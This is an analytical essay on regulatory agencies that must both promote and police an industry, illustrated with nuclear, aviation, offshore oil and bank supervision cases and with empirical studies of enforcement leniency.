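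Six years later, in *The Regulatory Process*, Bernstein was more cautious. He wrote that the claim that industries capture their regulators had gained credence partly through repetition, and that scholars had published few detailed studies of it. He also doubted that the commission form mattered much, because the differences among commissions seemed more important than their similarities. But he still thought regulation worked better when political leaders actively supported it. He noted that recent presidents had given low priority to commission appointments, even though commissions are supposed to rely on expertise.

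If an industry exerts its influence mainly through ministers and legislators, insulating the agency with a protected budget and fixed terms removes that route. Insulation does little good, and may do harm, if firms influence the agency directly through close contact with inspectors. The better remedies in that case are limits on staff moving between the agency and the industry, and independent sources of information. A government can also separate safety from promotion while keeping both offices under ministers.

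### Independence on paper

Formal provisions are a poor guide to how freely an agency acts. Carrigan and Poole cite Kirti Datla and Richard Revesz, who compared American agencies and found no feature that all the so-called independent ones share, not even protection of their heads from dismissal. That protection may be weaker than it looks, since American presidents have contested the limits on their power to remove commissioners. In developing countries, the turnover of central bank governors is a better measure of a bank's independence than the law is.

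An agency's insulation usually doesn't cover its funding. In December 1960 James Landis, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, reviewed the federal agencies for President-elect Kennedy. In his *Report on Regulatory Agencies to the President-Elect*, he called the classification of agencies as "independent" or "executive" meaningless. Companies filed 496 registrations of new shares with his old commission in fiscal 1950 and 1,628 in fiscal 1960, while the staff that Congress authorised fell from 1,060 to 954, or from about two employees per filing to 0.6. By law, a registration should normally have taken effect after 20 days, but it took 40 to 60.

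The Federal Power Commission was in greater trouble. In 1954 the Supreme Court confirmed its power over the prices charged by natural gas producers. The commission asked for an extra $300,000 and got $100,000. By 1960 it had 2,313 producer price cases pending and expected thousands more. It said it could not catch up before 2043, even with three times the staff. Meanwhile, producers could generally charge their new prices, provided they refunded any excess later. Landis doubted that all of that money would reach consumers.

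Landis thought the growing number of cases was the chief cause of delay across the agencies and that more money would only occasionally cure it. The Federal Power Commission had also put off its gas cases, hoping Congress would take away its power to decide them.

Many specialists regard self-funding as the most important protection. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, for example, gets its money from the Federal Reserve instead of from yearly votes in Congress. The law originally let it draw up to 12 percent of the Federal Reserve's operating expenses. That limit lasted for more than a decade, but in 2025 an ordinary majority in Congress cut it to 6.5 percent, as Lewis's objection would suggest.

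### What would count against the theory

If legislators insulate regulators mainly for people with bargaining power, agencies that protect unorganised people should be less insulated than those that reassure investors. Researchers could test this by comparing the two kinds of agency within the same country, including new ones such as the commission that Poland planned for enforcing the EU's AI Act. There would be serious doubt about the theory if governments regularly gave safety enforcers in the industries they promote as much control over money and cases as they give price regulators. The evidence would be especially strong if governments did this without pressure from investors, a recent disaster or an outside body such as the EU, and kept the protections after the agency had closed an important factory.

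Firms' behavior offers a separate test of the commitment problem. Firms should delay expensive safety measures in the hope of a waiver when the enforcer is under political control, and comply early when it is insulated. If both groups comply equally early, governments' promises are more believable than the game assumes, perhaps because ministers fear being known for backing down. Evidence that parties confident of re-election insulate their agencies as often as parties expecting defeat would weaken Moe's account.

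These tests are difficult because no one has a good general measure of regulatory success. Carrigan and Poole note that researchers can judge a central bank by inflation but have no equally clear outcome for most other regulators. A low accident rate may mean that an inspectorate is strict, that firms are careful anyway, or that a rare disaster has not happened yet.

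## Agencies told both to promote and to police an industry

The licences a safety regulator issues are easy to count, but it is hard to tell whether the regulator is responsible for a low accident rate. This difference matters most when an agency has a dual mandate to promote an industry and police it. Its officials may neglect safety even if no firm has captured them, because their superiors see the results of promotion much more clearly. The obvious remedy is to give the two jobs to separate agencies. The United States and Japan have done this several times, usually after a disaster.

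### How one job crowds out the other

*Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models workers who have several tasks, only some of which their employer can measure well. Paying for the measurable tasks draws effort away from the others. A teacher whose pay depends on test scores, for example, will spend less time on anything the tests leave out. An employer may therefore do better to pay a fixed wage, even if it can measure output well and its workers would respond to a bonus. The model also helps explain which tasks belong in the same job.

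Officials rarely earn bonuses, but they have other rewards to work for, such as a larger budget, a minister's thanks or a better next post. Let *e*₁ be an agency's effort on promotion and *e*₂ its effort on safety, and suppose the two together cost its staff

½(*e*₁² + *e*₂²) + *γe*₁*e*₂.

The last term says how the tasks affect each other. If *γ* is positive, doing more of one makes the other harder, perhaps because the same few engineers do both. If *γ* is negative, each task makes the other easier, perhaps because engineers who help a firm develop a reactor learn where it is likely to fail. Suppose a unit of promotion earns the agency a reward of 1, and a unit of safety, which superiors find harder to see, earns 0.6. The staff work on each task until one more unit would cost them as much as it earns:

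*e*₁ + *γe*₂ = 1 and *e*₂ + *γe*₁ = 0.6.

Solving these equations gives a safety effort of

*e*₂ = (0.6 − *γ*) / (1 − *γ*²).

An agency with no promotional work has an *e*₁ of zero, so it chooses a safety effort of 0.6 whatever *γ* is.

| | Promotion effort | Safety effort |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate agencies | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| One agency, tasks compete (*γ* = 0.5) | 0.93 | 0.13 |
| One agency, tasks help each other (*γ* = −0.5) | 1.73 | 1.47 |

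When the tasks compete, merging the agencies reduces promotion by 7 percent and safety by 78 percent, although nobody in the merged agency opposes safety. If ministers then become keener on growth and raise the reward for promotion from 1 to 1.2, safety effort falls to zero, even though the reward for safety is unchanged.

Ministers could restore the joint agency's safety effort to 0.6 by raising the reward for safety to 0.95, but they would need a better way to measure safety. They could instead cut the reward for promoting the industry to 0.3, which resembles paying a fixed wage, but a government that wants the industry to grow is unlikely to do this.

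The case for separation disappears when the tasks help each other. With these rewards, a joint agency puts more effort into safety than a separate one if *γ* is negative, and less if it is positive. In practice, nobody can look up the value of *γ*, and it may differ between industries.

### Which goals agencies neglect

Eric Biber (2009), in *Too Many Things to Do*, used this line of research to explain how American agencies behave. He expects an agency to neglect a goal that is hard for outsiders to measure and interferes with what the agency sees as its main job. This can happen even without pressure from interest groups. His main example is the US Forest Service, which has to provide timber, grazing and recreation while protecting wildlife and water. Some observers accuse it of putting timber first, and timber is easier to measure than the health of wildlife.

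Biber doubts that many agencies will try to solve the problem by finding better measures of the goals they neglect. An agency needs committed staff, so it tends to recruit people who believe in its main mission, and they have little reason to develop measures that would make that mission harder to pursue. Habits formed over decades are also an obstacle.

An agency with a dual mandate can also put safety ahead of promotion. The US Food and Drug Administration has to approve good drugs promptly and keep dangerous ones off the market, but Shleifer's vaccine example suggests that it errs towards caution, because deaths from an approved product are more visible than deaths from a delayed one. We should therefore expect a dual mandate to weaken safety enforcement only where promotion is the more visible job, as it usually is when accidents are rare.

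### Do agencies with two jobs perform worse?

In *Structured to Fail?*, Carrigan (2012) tested this on 144 American federal agencies. Between 2002 and 2008 the White House budget office scored almost every federal programme, partly on whether it had met its goals. Carrigan averaged the goal scores of 1,062 programmes to give each agency a score from 0 to 100.

| Type of agency | Number | Average score |
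|---|---|---|
| Only regulates | 11 | 63.3 |
| Does not regulate | 95 | 56.2 |
| Regulates and has another major function | 38 | 47.9 |

Some of this gap might reflect differences in funding or politics. The George W. Bush administration assigned the scores, and agencies with a conservative reputation did markedly better. After allowing for funding and political reputation, Carrigan still found that regulators with another major function scored about 9.5 points below the rest, a fifth of their average score. The gap was the same size when he compared agencies within the same department. Most other combinations of functions made no reliable difference.

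Carrigan also looked for a reason for the gap in surveys of federal employees. In the mixed agencies, 29 percent of staff strongly agreed that they knew how their work related to the agency's goals, compared with 32 percent in the other agencies. This uncertainty explained only part of the gap.

His results only partly support the multitask model. If officials sacrificed regulation to their other work, their regulatory programmes should have scored worse than the rest. But the mixed agencies averaged 49.0 on regulation and 48.2 on everything else, so they seem to have done both jobs poorly. The scores may miss some neglect of safety, because they measure whether a programme met its own goals, and a regulator can set itself easy goals. Many of the other functions were also very different from promotion, since the budget office's categories included research, grants and loans.

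The comparison also does not show that splitting an agency would improve it. Legislators may have combined functions mainly where the work was already difficult, so the combined agencies might have performed worse anyway. But if politicians tend to break up the worst combined agencies, the ones that survive make combination look better than it is.

In his later book of the same title, Carrigan argues that one agency can sometimes pursue conflicting goals better than two. Goals can conflict even though the tasks that serve them support each other. Suppose each unit of safety effort in the example delays projects enough to cancel 0.3 units of promotion. A joint agency's net reward for safety is then only 0.3. But if *γ* is −0.5, the agency still puts 1.07 into safety, compared with 0.6 for a separate safety agency.

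After the financial crisis, critics wanted the Federal Reserve, America's central bank, to stop supervising banks because it might be tempted to hide their problems when its own monetary policy had contributed to them. Its defenders, including the former chairman Paul Volcker, replied that supervising banks gave it knowledge it needed for monetary policy. In 2010 Congress let the Fed keep supervising large banks, added a vice chair responsible for supervision, and moved consumer protection to a new bureau.

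An agency can separate groups with conflicting goals by giving them different managers or putting them in different cities. Carrigan warns that this stops the groups from sharing information, though such sharing may have been the reason for putting them in one agency. He thinks this is partly why agencies that combine conflicting goals perform worse even when their staff understand those goals.

Narrow agencies also have drawbacks. Lee argues in *Beyond Agency Core Mission* that officials who concentrate on a core mission leave gaps, because some hazards fall outside every agency's mission. Two agencies also have to coordinate, and both may need to hire the same kinds of expert. This duplication would be most difficult in a new industry with only a handful of qualified engineers.

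### The Atomic Energy Commission

A 1954 act made the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) responsible both for encouraging nuclear power and for regulating its safety, according to *History*, an account by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which later took over the AEC's safety work. The AEC tried to protect the public without imposing requirements that would hold back the industry's growth.

The AEC first tried to separate promotion from regulation internally. In 1961 it took its regulatory staff out of the general manager's office and gave them their own director, and two years later moved them to a different site. But *The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (Gross 1976) points out that the same five commissioners still controlled both sides. They rarely refused a licence. By the time the public could speak at a hearing, AEC staff had spent about a year on the application and had often settled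 any problems with the electricity company, so objectors thought the result was already decided. Rare refusals are weak evidence of laxity, though, because a firm may fix its design during the review.

By the early 1970s many critics thought the AEC's rules on radiation, reactor safety and plant siting were too weak. Supporters of nuclear power also came to favour separating the agency's regulatory and promotional roles. In October 1974 President Ford signed the law abolishing the AEC (Wellock and Boyle 2025, *Atomic Fission*). The following January the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over regulation, and a research agency that later became part of the Department of Energy took over development.

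Soon after the split, in March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. One of the NRC's own commissioners told the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) that the NRC was still "fundamentally geared to trying to nurture a growing industry". The inquiry's chapter *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission* says that key officials below the top still held some of the AEC's promotional philosophy.

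They gave specific examples:

- NRC officials could label a problem that affected many plants "generic", and then license each plant before anyone had solved it.
- They were reluctant to apply new safety standards to plants that already had licences.
- Inspectors often failed to make their own evaluations and relied heavily on the industry's records.
- The NRC had only limited power to impose fines, and made minimal use of it.

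Congress had removed the NRC's duty to promote nuclear power, but nearly five years after the split the agency kept many of the habits that went with it. It still put most of its attention into licensing, which produces a visible result, so it was still rewarded for promotion. The inquiry thought attitudes had to change as well as structure, so it wanted a single administrator from outside the NRC who could bring in new staff.

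Accident inquiries look for faults, and this one could not observe how the AEC would have behaved in 1979. The NRC may have been stricter than its predecessor but still not strict enough. The agency survived attempts to dismantle it, and over the next ten years it changed many of the practices the inquiry had criticised.

### Aviation and the Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also began with a duty to promote its industry. In May 1996 a ValuJet airliner crashed in Florida, killing all 110 people on board, and later that year Congress removed promotion from the FAA's duties. The change was limited, because the law still requires the FAA's head to encourage the development of civil aeronautics. In 2009 Biber still listed the FAA among agencies with conflicting goals.

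The new wording did not give the FAA any more engineers. The agency had long allowed manufacturers' employees to make some safety checks on its behalf, and in 2005 it set up a programme that let large manufacturers choose and manage these employees themselves. Boeing's staff did much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, whose software could push the plane's nose down because of a single faulty sensor. The software contributed to crashes in Indonesia in 2018 and Ethiopia in 2019 that killed 346 people. Investigators found that Boeing had made the software more powerful during development and that key FAA officials did not know this.

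The FAA's old dual mandate can explain only a small part of this failure. The agency's acting head told the Senate in March 2019 that taking back all the delegated work would require about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion, which points to a lack of enforcement capacity. Congress had also encouraged the FAA to delegate more, most recently in a law passed three weeks before the first crash. Legislators who wanted faster certification could get it even without the word "promote" in the statute.

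Delegation also creates a dual mandate inside the firm. A Boeing engineer who checks a plane for the FAA works for a company that needs to deliver it on time. The company notices a late delivery immediately but may never know that a careful check prevented an accident. Congress responded in December 2020 by requiring the FAA to approve the employees whom manufacturers choose for this work and introducing penalties for managers who interfere with them.

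The FAA became stricter after the next visible failure, in January 2024, when a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight. It capped Boeing's production of the model at 38 a month for well over a year. The agency could therefore impose a heavy cost on Boeing even while it still depended on the company's engineers.

### Offshore oil after Deepwater Horizon

In 1982 James Watt, President Reagan's interior secretary, created the Minerals Management Service (MMS) and soon made it responsible for both regulating offshore drilling and collecting the money that oil companies owed the government. The agency also sold the companies their leases. *Conflict of Interest That Led to the Gulf Oil Disaster* (Honigsberg, 2011) traces the 2010 oil spill to Watt's decision to combine regulation and revenue collection in one agency.

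Few agencies have had such a measurable reason to favour production as the US Minerals Management Service (MMS). It collected about $13 billion a year, more than any other federal agency except the Internal Revenue Service. From 1998, receipts that Congress let it keep often covered 40 to 50 percent of its discretionary budget. It had 60 inspectors for 3,795 production platforms in the Gulf of Mexico, or about one for every 63, and ten inspectors for 23 platforms off the Pacific coast.

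In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 people and released several million barrels of oil into the Gulf of Mexico. A month later the interior secretary, Ken Salazar, announced that he would divide the Minerals Management Service's "three distinct and conflicting missions". By October 2011 he had replaced the agency with a revenue office, a leasing bureau, and a Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement.

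The agency's structure was not the only possible cause. A Cato Institute review of Carrigan's book notes that politicians welcomed the combined agency in 1982 and generally praised it until the spill. In 1995 Congress reduced the payments that companies owed on deepwater oil, which gave the MMS a mission to sell more leases. A separate safety bureau would have faced the same Congress. The differences in inspection between the Gulf and the Pacific also suggest that something besides structure mattered, since the same agency regulated both.

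Honigsberg doubted that the new arrangement would remove the conflict. The leasing and safety bureaus reported to the same assistant secretary, and all three new bodies ultimately answered to the interior secretary, who still wanted the revenue. Later events partly support his view. The safety bureau issued stricter rules on preventing blowouts in 2016, then relaxed some of them in 2019 under a president who wanted more drilling. Splitting the MMS had moved the conflict up to the head of the department, where politicians could favor either drilling or safety.

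### Japan after Fukushima

Before 2011, Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency belonged to the economy ministry, which also promoted nuclear power. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi plant. Critics blamed close ties among electricity companies, regulators and politicians, and the prime minister, Naoto Kan, called for the safety agency to leave the ministry. Carrigan describes the government's plan, announced that August, to merge the safety agency with an advisory commission and put the combined body under the environment ministry.

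The Nuclear Regulation Authority, which Japan finally created in September 2012, was more independent than this plan suggested. It has five commissioners and is attached to the environment ministry, but the minister does not direct its decisions. In 2013 it issued new standards that existing reactors had to meet before they could restart. The inquiry into Three Mile Island had found the NRC reluctant to apply new standards to existing reactors. No Japanese reactor ran between September 2013 and August 2015. In November 2024 the authority formally rejected a restart for the first time, at the Tsuruga plant, because the operator could not rule out an active fault beneath the reactor.

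This is the best record of the four, but separation was not the only cause. The disaster turned much of the public against nuclear power, a new law gave the regulator stronger powers, and courts and local governments also kept reactors closed. An agency inside the economy ministry might have become stricter too, at least for a few years.

In 2023 Japan's parliament moved the limit on how long reactors may operate from the nuclear safety law to an electricity law that the economy ministry administers. The ministry can now let reactors run beyond 60 years by not counting certain periods when they were shut down. The ministry, which promotes nuclear power, therefore again decides whether to seek more years of output from old plants, although the Nuclear Regulation Authority still has to check that ageing reactors are safe and can prevent an extension.

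### Changes to the American nuclear regulator

Critics disagree about whether the NRC is too lenient or too strict. In *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?*, the campaign group Project On Government Oversight accused it of giving in to the industry for nearly twenty years and letting serious safety problems fester. Devanney takes the opposite view in *TMI Lessons*, objecting that official inquiries treated the Three Mile Island accident as intolerable although it caused no detectable radiation harm to the public.

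The multitask model partly supports the charge of over-regulation. A safety-only agency chooses an effort of 0.6 however valuable the industry's product is, because it gets no reward for the product. Suppose an extra year of review prevents 0.1 expected deaths from a reactor accident, while the coal plant that the reactor would have replaced kills 20 people a year. The review reduces net social benefit, but nobody will blame the nuclear regulator for the coal deaths. Requiring the regulator to consider the benefits of nuclear power could correct this, but it risks bringing back the AEC's problem.

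Congress took a step in this direction in 2024 with the ADVANCE Act, which passed with large majorities from both parties. It required the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to add efficiency to its mission statement and to regulate without unnecessarily limiting the use of nuclear energy. President Trump went further in May 2025 with Executive Order 14300, in which he complained that only two of the reactors the NRC had authorised since 1978 had entered commercial operation. He set deadlines for the NRC's decisions, including 18 months for a new reactor, and ordered a "wholesale revision" of its regulations, as quoted in *Navigating Nuclear* (National Law Review, 2026). *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs* (Goldberg, 2026) describes the order as telling the NRC to refocus on encouraging new nuclear power.

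The NRC proposed a broad overhaul of its reactor rules in September 2026 and finished several narrower changes that autumn. In October it finalised a rule that lets companies reuse analyses and test data from reactors they demonstrated with the energy or defence departments. In November it published new procedures for licensing disputes, with strict deadlines for hearings and rulings. The new procedures apply only to cases it announces on or after December 3, so their effect on safety is still unknown.

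The November changes also affect the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of independent experts that Congress wrote into law in 1957. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) reports that the committee will concentrate on issues that are "novel or noteworthy". The NRC will no longer have to send it licence renewal applications, and the committee will lose its regular review of the NRC's safety research and its right to a reply within 90 days when it recommends a new rule. These changes take effect in February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections. The NRC estimates that they will save less than $400,000 a year, so the main benefit would have to be faster or better-focused reviews.

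Opponents see a return to regulators promoting the nuclear industry. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports concerns that the rule could bypass independent civilian oversight, partly because some military data may be secret. The Union of Concerned Scientists and Oregon's energy department were among the sceptics. The NRC has also been losing staff unusually fast, and the White House's proposed budget for fiscal 2027 would cut nearly 200 more posts. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the people leaving were the most senior and experienced. The president dismissed another commissioner in June 2025, which may make the remaining ones more cautious about missing a deadline.

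Supporters, including the Heritage Foundation and the reactor companies Valar Atomics and Deep Fission, reply that the traditional route to a licence is slow and expensive. The NRC says it will still review every application independently, and it added wording to the data rule to confirm that safety standards have not changed. The advisory committee's chairman endorsed the committee's narrower role. If officials were repeating work that another department had done well, dropping that work would save time without reducing safety.

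Deadlines for hearings may not speed up construction much. Gross cites a survey of delays at 28 reactors due to start running in 1973. Legal challenges accounted for a total of nine months of delay across all the plants, compared with 84 for poor labour productivity and 68 for late equipment. But the survey is old, and it does not measure the cost of the safety requirements themselves, which many critics of the NRC now object to most.

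The Department of Energy, not the NRC, still has the AEC's formal duty to develop nuclear power. But the NRC's superiors now reward speed more than they used to, while the quality of a safety review is as hard to see as ever. In the example, that change cuts safety effort to zero when the tasks compete. It would be reassuring if the NRC rejected a weak application when a deadline arrived, or took longer and accepted the criticism. Approving nearly everything on time with fewer experienced staff would be a bad sign, though not proof, since good applications would produce the same record.

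### When separation helps

Giving promotion and safety to separate agencies helps most when the two duties compete for the same staff and the safety agency can find out what it needs without the promoters' help. This is mostly true of inspecting an existing power station, where inspectors can enter the plant, test equipment and demand records. It is much less true of certifying new flight software, because the people who understand the software work for the manufacturer. An agency certifying that software needs its own engineers, which removing its promotional duty does not provide.

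The effect of a split also depends on who controls the new agency. Suppose ministers give safety to a separate agency but reduce its reward from 0.6 to 0.1 by ignoring its reports and cutting its budget. The agency then chooses a safety effort of 0.1, slightly less than the joint agency's 0.13. Ministers could do this unintentionally, but Moe's theory gives reason to expect that some opponents of strict enforcement will want a split that leaves the regulator isolated and underfunded. A separate safety agency therefore also needs a protected budget and the other features of insulation.

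Where the tasks complement each other, a government can keep them in one agency and have an outside body check the results. In one version Biber describes, the outside body can only comment, which adds little burden but is easy to ignore. In the other, it can block a decision, as when American agencies must consult the Fish and Wildlife Service before taking actions that could harm endangered species. Members of the public can sue to enforce that requirement. The power to block makes neglect harder but also brings litigation and delay, and a government in a hurry may then try to weaken the outside body.

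An outside body that checks the agency needs its own access to information, or it will repeat what the promoters tell it. It also works better if it publishes its findings, because legislators and the public can then measure something besides licences and revenue. Governments that have placed AI safety bodies inside departments responsible for promoting AI could add such a check without reorganising the department. If the department's leaders can suppress the findings or remove the experts who produce them, separating promotion from regulation is probably safer, even if it duplicates some work.

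## Unwilling or unable: what enforcement records show

When a regulator brings few cases against an industry, critics tend to blame politics, while the regulator's staff tend to blame a lack of people and money. Both explanations predict few fines, so most published records don't distinguish between them. A few researchers have found better tests, similar to Holland's comparison of rich and poor districts. Their results suggest that capable agencies hold back when enforcement threatens jobs, though a shortage of skilled staff also explains part of the leniency.

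### Why counting fines does not settle it

The number of fines equals the number of breaches, times the share inspectors find, times the share of those that officials fine. Three regulators could therefore each issue 20 fines a year for different reasons.

| | Breaches | Share found | Share of those fined | Fines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms mostly comply | 25 | 80% | 100% | 20 |
| Inspectors miss most breaches | 400 | 5% | 100% | 20 |
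| Officials are lenient | 400 | 80% | 6.25% | 20 |

Trends in fines are hard to interpret because enforcement changes how firms behave. Gray and Deily (1996) found that greater enforcement at American steel plants increased compliance, which then led to less enforcement. A regulator that becomes stricter may therefore issue more fines at first and fewer later, so a fall in fines can result from either better compliance or neglected enforcement.

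A better test compares how two enforcers treat the same firm, or how one enforcer treats similar firms that differ in how politically damaging it would be to punish them. Konisky's inspection rates and Carrigan's agency scores allow neither comparison, so they are more useful for showing that enforcement varies than for explaining why.

### Two examiners for the same bank

American banks with a state charter answer to both the state's banking department and a federal agency, either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. Since the mid-1990s the two supervisors have taken turns examining most of these banks, every 12 or 18 months. Congress wanted to reduce red tape, but the rotation also offers a good way to compare the supervisors, because its fixed timetable sends federal examiners to sound banks as well as troubled ones. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca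 and colleagues, 2013) used examinations from 1996 to 2010 to compare how the two supervisors rated the same bank under the same rules.

Each examination ends with a rating from 1, for a sound bank, to 5, for one that causes extreme concern. Federal examiners made 62 percent of the downgrades, and 69 percent of those to a rating of 3 or worse. State examiners made 55 percent of the upgrades, partly undoing the federal decisions. Federal and state examiners differed most when rating management, where they probably have the most discretion. In the quarters after a federal examination, banks held more capital and reported more bad loans, but their lending grew no more slowly.

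State examiners seem to have missed or tolerated some real problems, so federal ratings probably weren't worse just because federal examiners were too harsh. The gap between federal and state ratings was larger in states where more banks failed, and a bank with a gap one standard deviation larger than usual was 40 percent more likely to end up in severe distress.

Agarwal and colleagues then asked why state examiners were more lenient in some places and years than in others. Local economic conditions had the largest effect. The gap between state and federal ratings was about 50 percent wider when a state's unemployment was one standard deviation higher, and about 20 percent wider when its house price growth was one standard deviation lower. They interpret this to mean that state supervisors did not want to endanger local jobs and lending.

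Enforcement capacity also mattered, though examiners' skill apparently mattered more than their number. The gap was about 25 percent wider in states where examiner quality was one standard deviation lower, and 10 percent wider where training spending was one standard deviation lower. States with more experienced examiners were also stricter. Neither the number of examiners per bank nor the department's budget relative to the assets it supervised made a reliable difference.

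The study found no support for capture, but its test for capture was weaker. Corruption convictions of state officials did not predict leniency, but they cover the whole state government, not just bank examiners. The study also used the share of examiners who later found jobs in finance to measure both examiner quality and the revolving door. States with a higher share were stricter, which suggests that examiners do not go easy on future employers. But those states may also have had better examiners, whose strictness could have hidden a revolving-door effect. State supervisors were especially lenient towards large banks, which pay them higher fees but also employ more people and are harder to understand, so this result fits all three explanations.

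The rotation gives strong evidence that the two supervisors differ, but the evidence for why they differ comes from ordinary comparisons between states and years. For example, a wider gap during a downturn could also mean that federal examiners had become stricter. The banks were mostly small, and only those rated 1 or 2 at their last examination could take part.

### Sparing large employers

Steel is a more direct case of officials weighing enforcement against jobs. In the late 1970s, American regulators had to apply tougher air-quality standards to an industry that was already shrinking. *Enforcement of Pollution Regulations in a Declining Industry* (Deily and Gray, 1989) covers 49 plants, which made up nearly all of the country's integrated steel capacity in 1976. By 1987, 21 of them had closed or lost most of their capacity. Only 16 of the 45 plants with usable records counted as compliant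 in 1981, so regulators had many violations to pursue.

Deily and Gray estimated each plant's chance of closing from factors such as its location, products and age. They compared this estimate with the number of enforcement actions the plant faced each year, allowing for its emissions, the cost of compliance and whether the area already met its air-quality standards. Regulators took fewer actions against plants that were likely to close and against major local employers. Plants predicted to face heavy enforcement were also more likely to close, so regulators had reason to fear that enforcement would lead to job losses.

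The finding about failing plants also fits the capacity explanation. A plant that will soon shut has little reason to buy pollution equipment, so a regulator with few staff may sensibly go elsewhere. A staff shortage does less to explain why regulators would spare major employers, which are easy to find and do a lot of harm if left polluting. But sparing them was not necessarily wrong. Deily and Gray model a regulator who weighs unemployment and lost local services against cleaner air, and such a regulator would sometimes be lenient for the public's benefit. With so few plants, a handful of unusual cases could shift the estimates.

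The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices company accounts, seems to treat large employers in a similar way. In *Government Preferences and SEC Enforcement*, Heese (2014) examined 93,207 yearly records from 11,400 listed companies between 1982 and 2012. He matched companies in the top quarter by number of employees with others that had similar assets, accounting quality, political donations and distance from an SEC office. In a given year, the large employers had a 0.5 percent chance of misstating their accounts and later facing SEC action for it, compared with 1.3 percent for the matched companies.

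Large employers' accounting was no better than that of smaller employers, and on several measures it was worse. The SEC also sent them fewer letters questioning their filings, which suggests that the leniency begins before the agency opens a case. Heese found that this leniency was stronger in presidential election years for companies based in closely contested states with many electoral votes. Companies that provided a large share of the jobs in a district with high unemployment also faced less enforcement if their representative sat on a committee that oversees the SEC.

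SEC officials have been fairly open about considering how enforcement affects jobs. Robert Khuzami, a former head of enforcement, said the agency should ask whether charging a whole company would hurt innocent employees. He cited the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after the government pursued it. Mary Jo White, an SEC chair, also defended prosecutors who consider such consequences.

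Heese could see only the cases that the SEC finished, not those it dropped or never opened. His matched sample contained 152 yearly records with an enforcement action, so the comparison is roughly 40 cases against 110. A hidden difference between the two groups could explain the result if it changed the odds of being a large employer by a factor of more than about 1.55. In *The politics of SEC enforcement or is it data mining?*, the finance scholar J. R. Varma questioned whether the pattern was real. The concern is more serious for the election results, because a researcher can define a politically important state in many ways. The main finding remained in the peer-reviewed version, Heese (2019), *The Political Influence of Voters’ Interests on SEC Enforcement*.

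Regulators also go easier on other parts of government. *When Governments Regulate Governments*, by Konisky and Teodoro, compares public and private providers of similar services, such as drinking water and energy, under American clean air and drinking water laws. The public bodies broke the rules more often, yet regulators were less likely to penalise them. Regulators had the same legal duties towards both, but a fine on a public water company comes out of public money, and regulators can rarely close it. Public bodies also have political allies and are more likely to win an appeal. The same reasoning may apply to a private company whose services the government cannot easily replace.

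### What superiors measure and when voters vote

If officials are choosing which firms to spare, their choices should change when their own rewards change. China created a good test of this in 2003, when the central government set new targets for water quality and began using readings from its several hundred monitoring stations on the main rivers in deciding which local officials to promote. Because a station detects pollution only from upstream, officials had a strong reason to control factories just upstream of a station and much less reason to control those just downstream.

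*Watering Down Environmental Regulation in China* (He, Wang and Zhang, 2020) compared factories upstream and downstream of water-quality monitoring stations. The upstream factories emitted 57 percent less pollution and were 24 percent less productive, mainly because they spent more on pollution-control equipment, according to *Productivity in Polluting Industries*, a University of Chicago summary of the study. The productivity gap did not exist before 2003, and the stricter regulation reached only a few kilometres upstream.

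Officials who could control the factory upstream of the station could presumably have controlled its downstream neighbour, which is strong evidence that they chose where to enforce. But they may not have had enough staff to control both. In that case, some factory would have escaped anyway, and the promotion rules explain only which one. The study also infers what officials did mainly from what happened at the factories.

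Measuring only part of the harm can have similar effects. *The Consequences of Spatially Differentiated Water Pollution Regulation in China* (Chen, Kahn and colleagues, 2016) found that rules for the Yangtze concentrated on one measured type of pollution, which left officials with little reason to reduce others. As in the multitask model, officials worked on what their superiors could see. The rules also pushed polluting industry upstream, where its waste harmed more of the river.

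The evidence that elections affect enforcement is weaker. In *The Political Economy of Anti-Bribery Enforcement*, Cohen and Li (2024) studied enforcement of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, an American law against bribing foreign officials, using a sample of 8,677 listed companies with subsidiaries in the United States and abroad from 1985 to 2017. Senate elections take place in different states in different years, on dates known long in advance, so companies' misconduct is unlikely to follow the same timetable. Before a Senate election in a state where they operated, foreign companies became over 21 percent more likely to face enforcement, while comparable American companies did not.

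The cases brought before elections also tended to be weaker. In a summary for the Cato Institute, Cohen and Li explain that enforcement was lower in industries with many establishments in the state and higher against foreign companies that competed with American ones. This suggests protection for domestic firms, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Cohen and Li put the increase at 20 percent in the summary, dated 15 February 2023, and at over 200 percent in a draft dated the next day.

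It is also unclear how a senator could speed up a federal case that may have taken years to investigate. Cohen and Li report a stronger effect when the senator chairs the Judiciary Committee, which oversees the Justice Department, but only one senator holds that position at a time. The Harvard law professor Matthew Stephenson argued in *Do Individual US Senators Manipulate the Timing of FCPA Enforcement Actions?* (2022) that the conclusions of an early draft of their study did not hold up. Cohen and Li's study deserves the least weight of the five main studies.

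### The evidence for limited capacity

Some patterns in enforcement have no obvious political explanation. Kedia and Rajgopal (2011), in *Do the SEC's enforcement preferences affect corporate misconduct?*, found that the SEC was more likely to investigate companies close to its offices. Visiting a distant company takes more time and money, and few politicians would ask an agency to spare companies because they are far away. Companies near the SEC were also less likely to have to correct their accounts later, which suggests that the threat of investigation deterred misconduct.

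An agency can also have so little capacity that leniency in individual cases hardly affects enforcement. The Federal Power Commission's backlog of gas cases was too large for even a determined staff to clear.

A shortage of staff and money often explains how few firms a regulator pursues, while politics may explain which ones. Suppose an agency can investigate 50 of 200 suspected breaches, and a quarter of the suspected firms are large employers. If it chose at random, about 12 of its cases would involve large employers. If only 3 do, the agency is probably sparing them, even though it is also short of staff. More money would let it open more cases but would not by itself end the favouritism.

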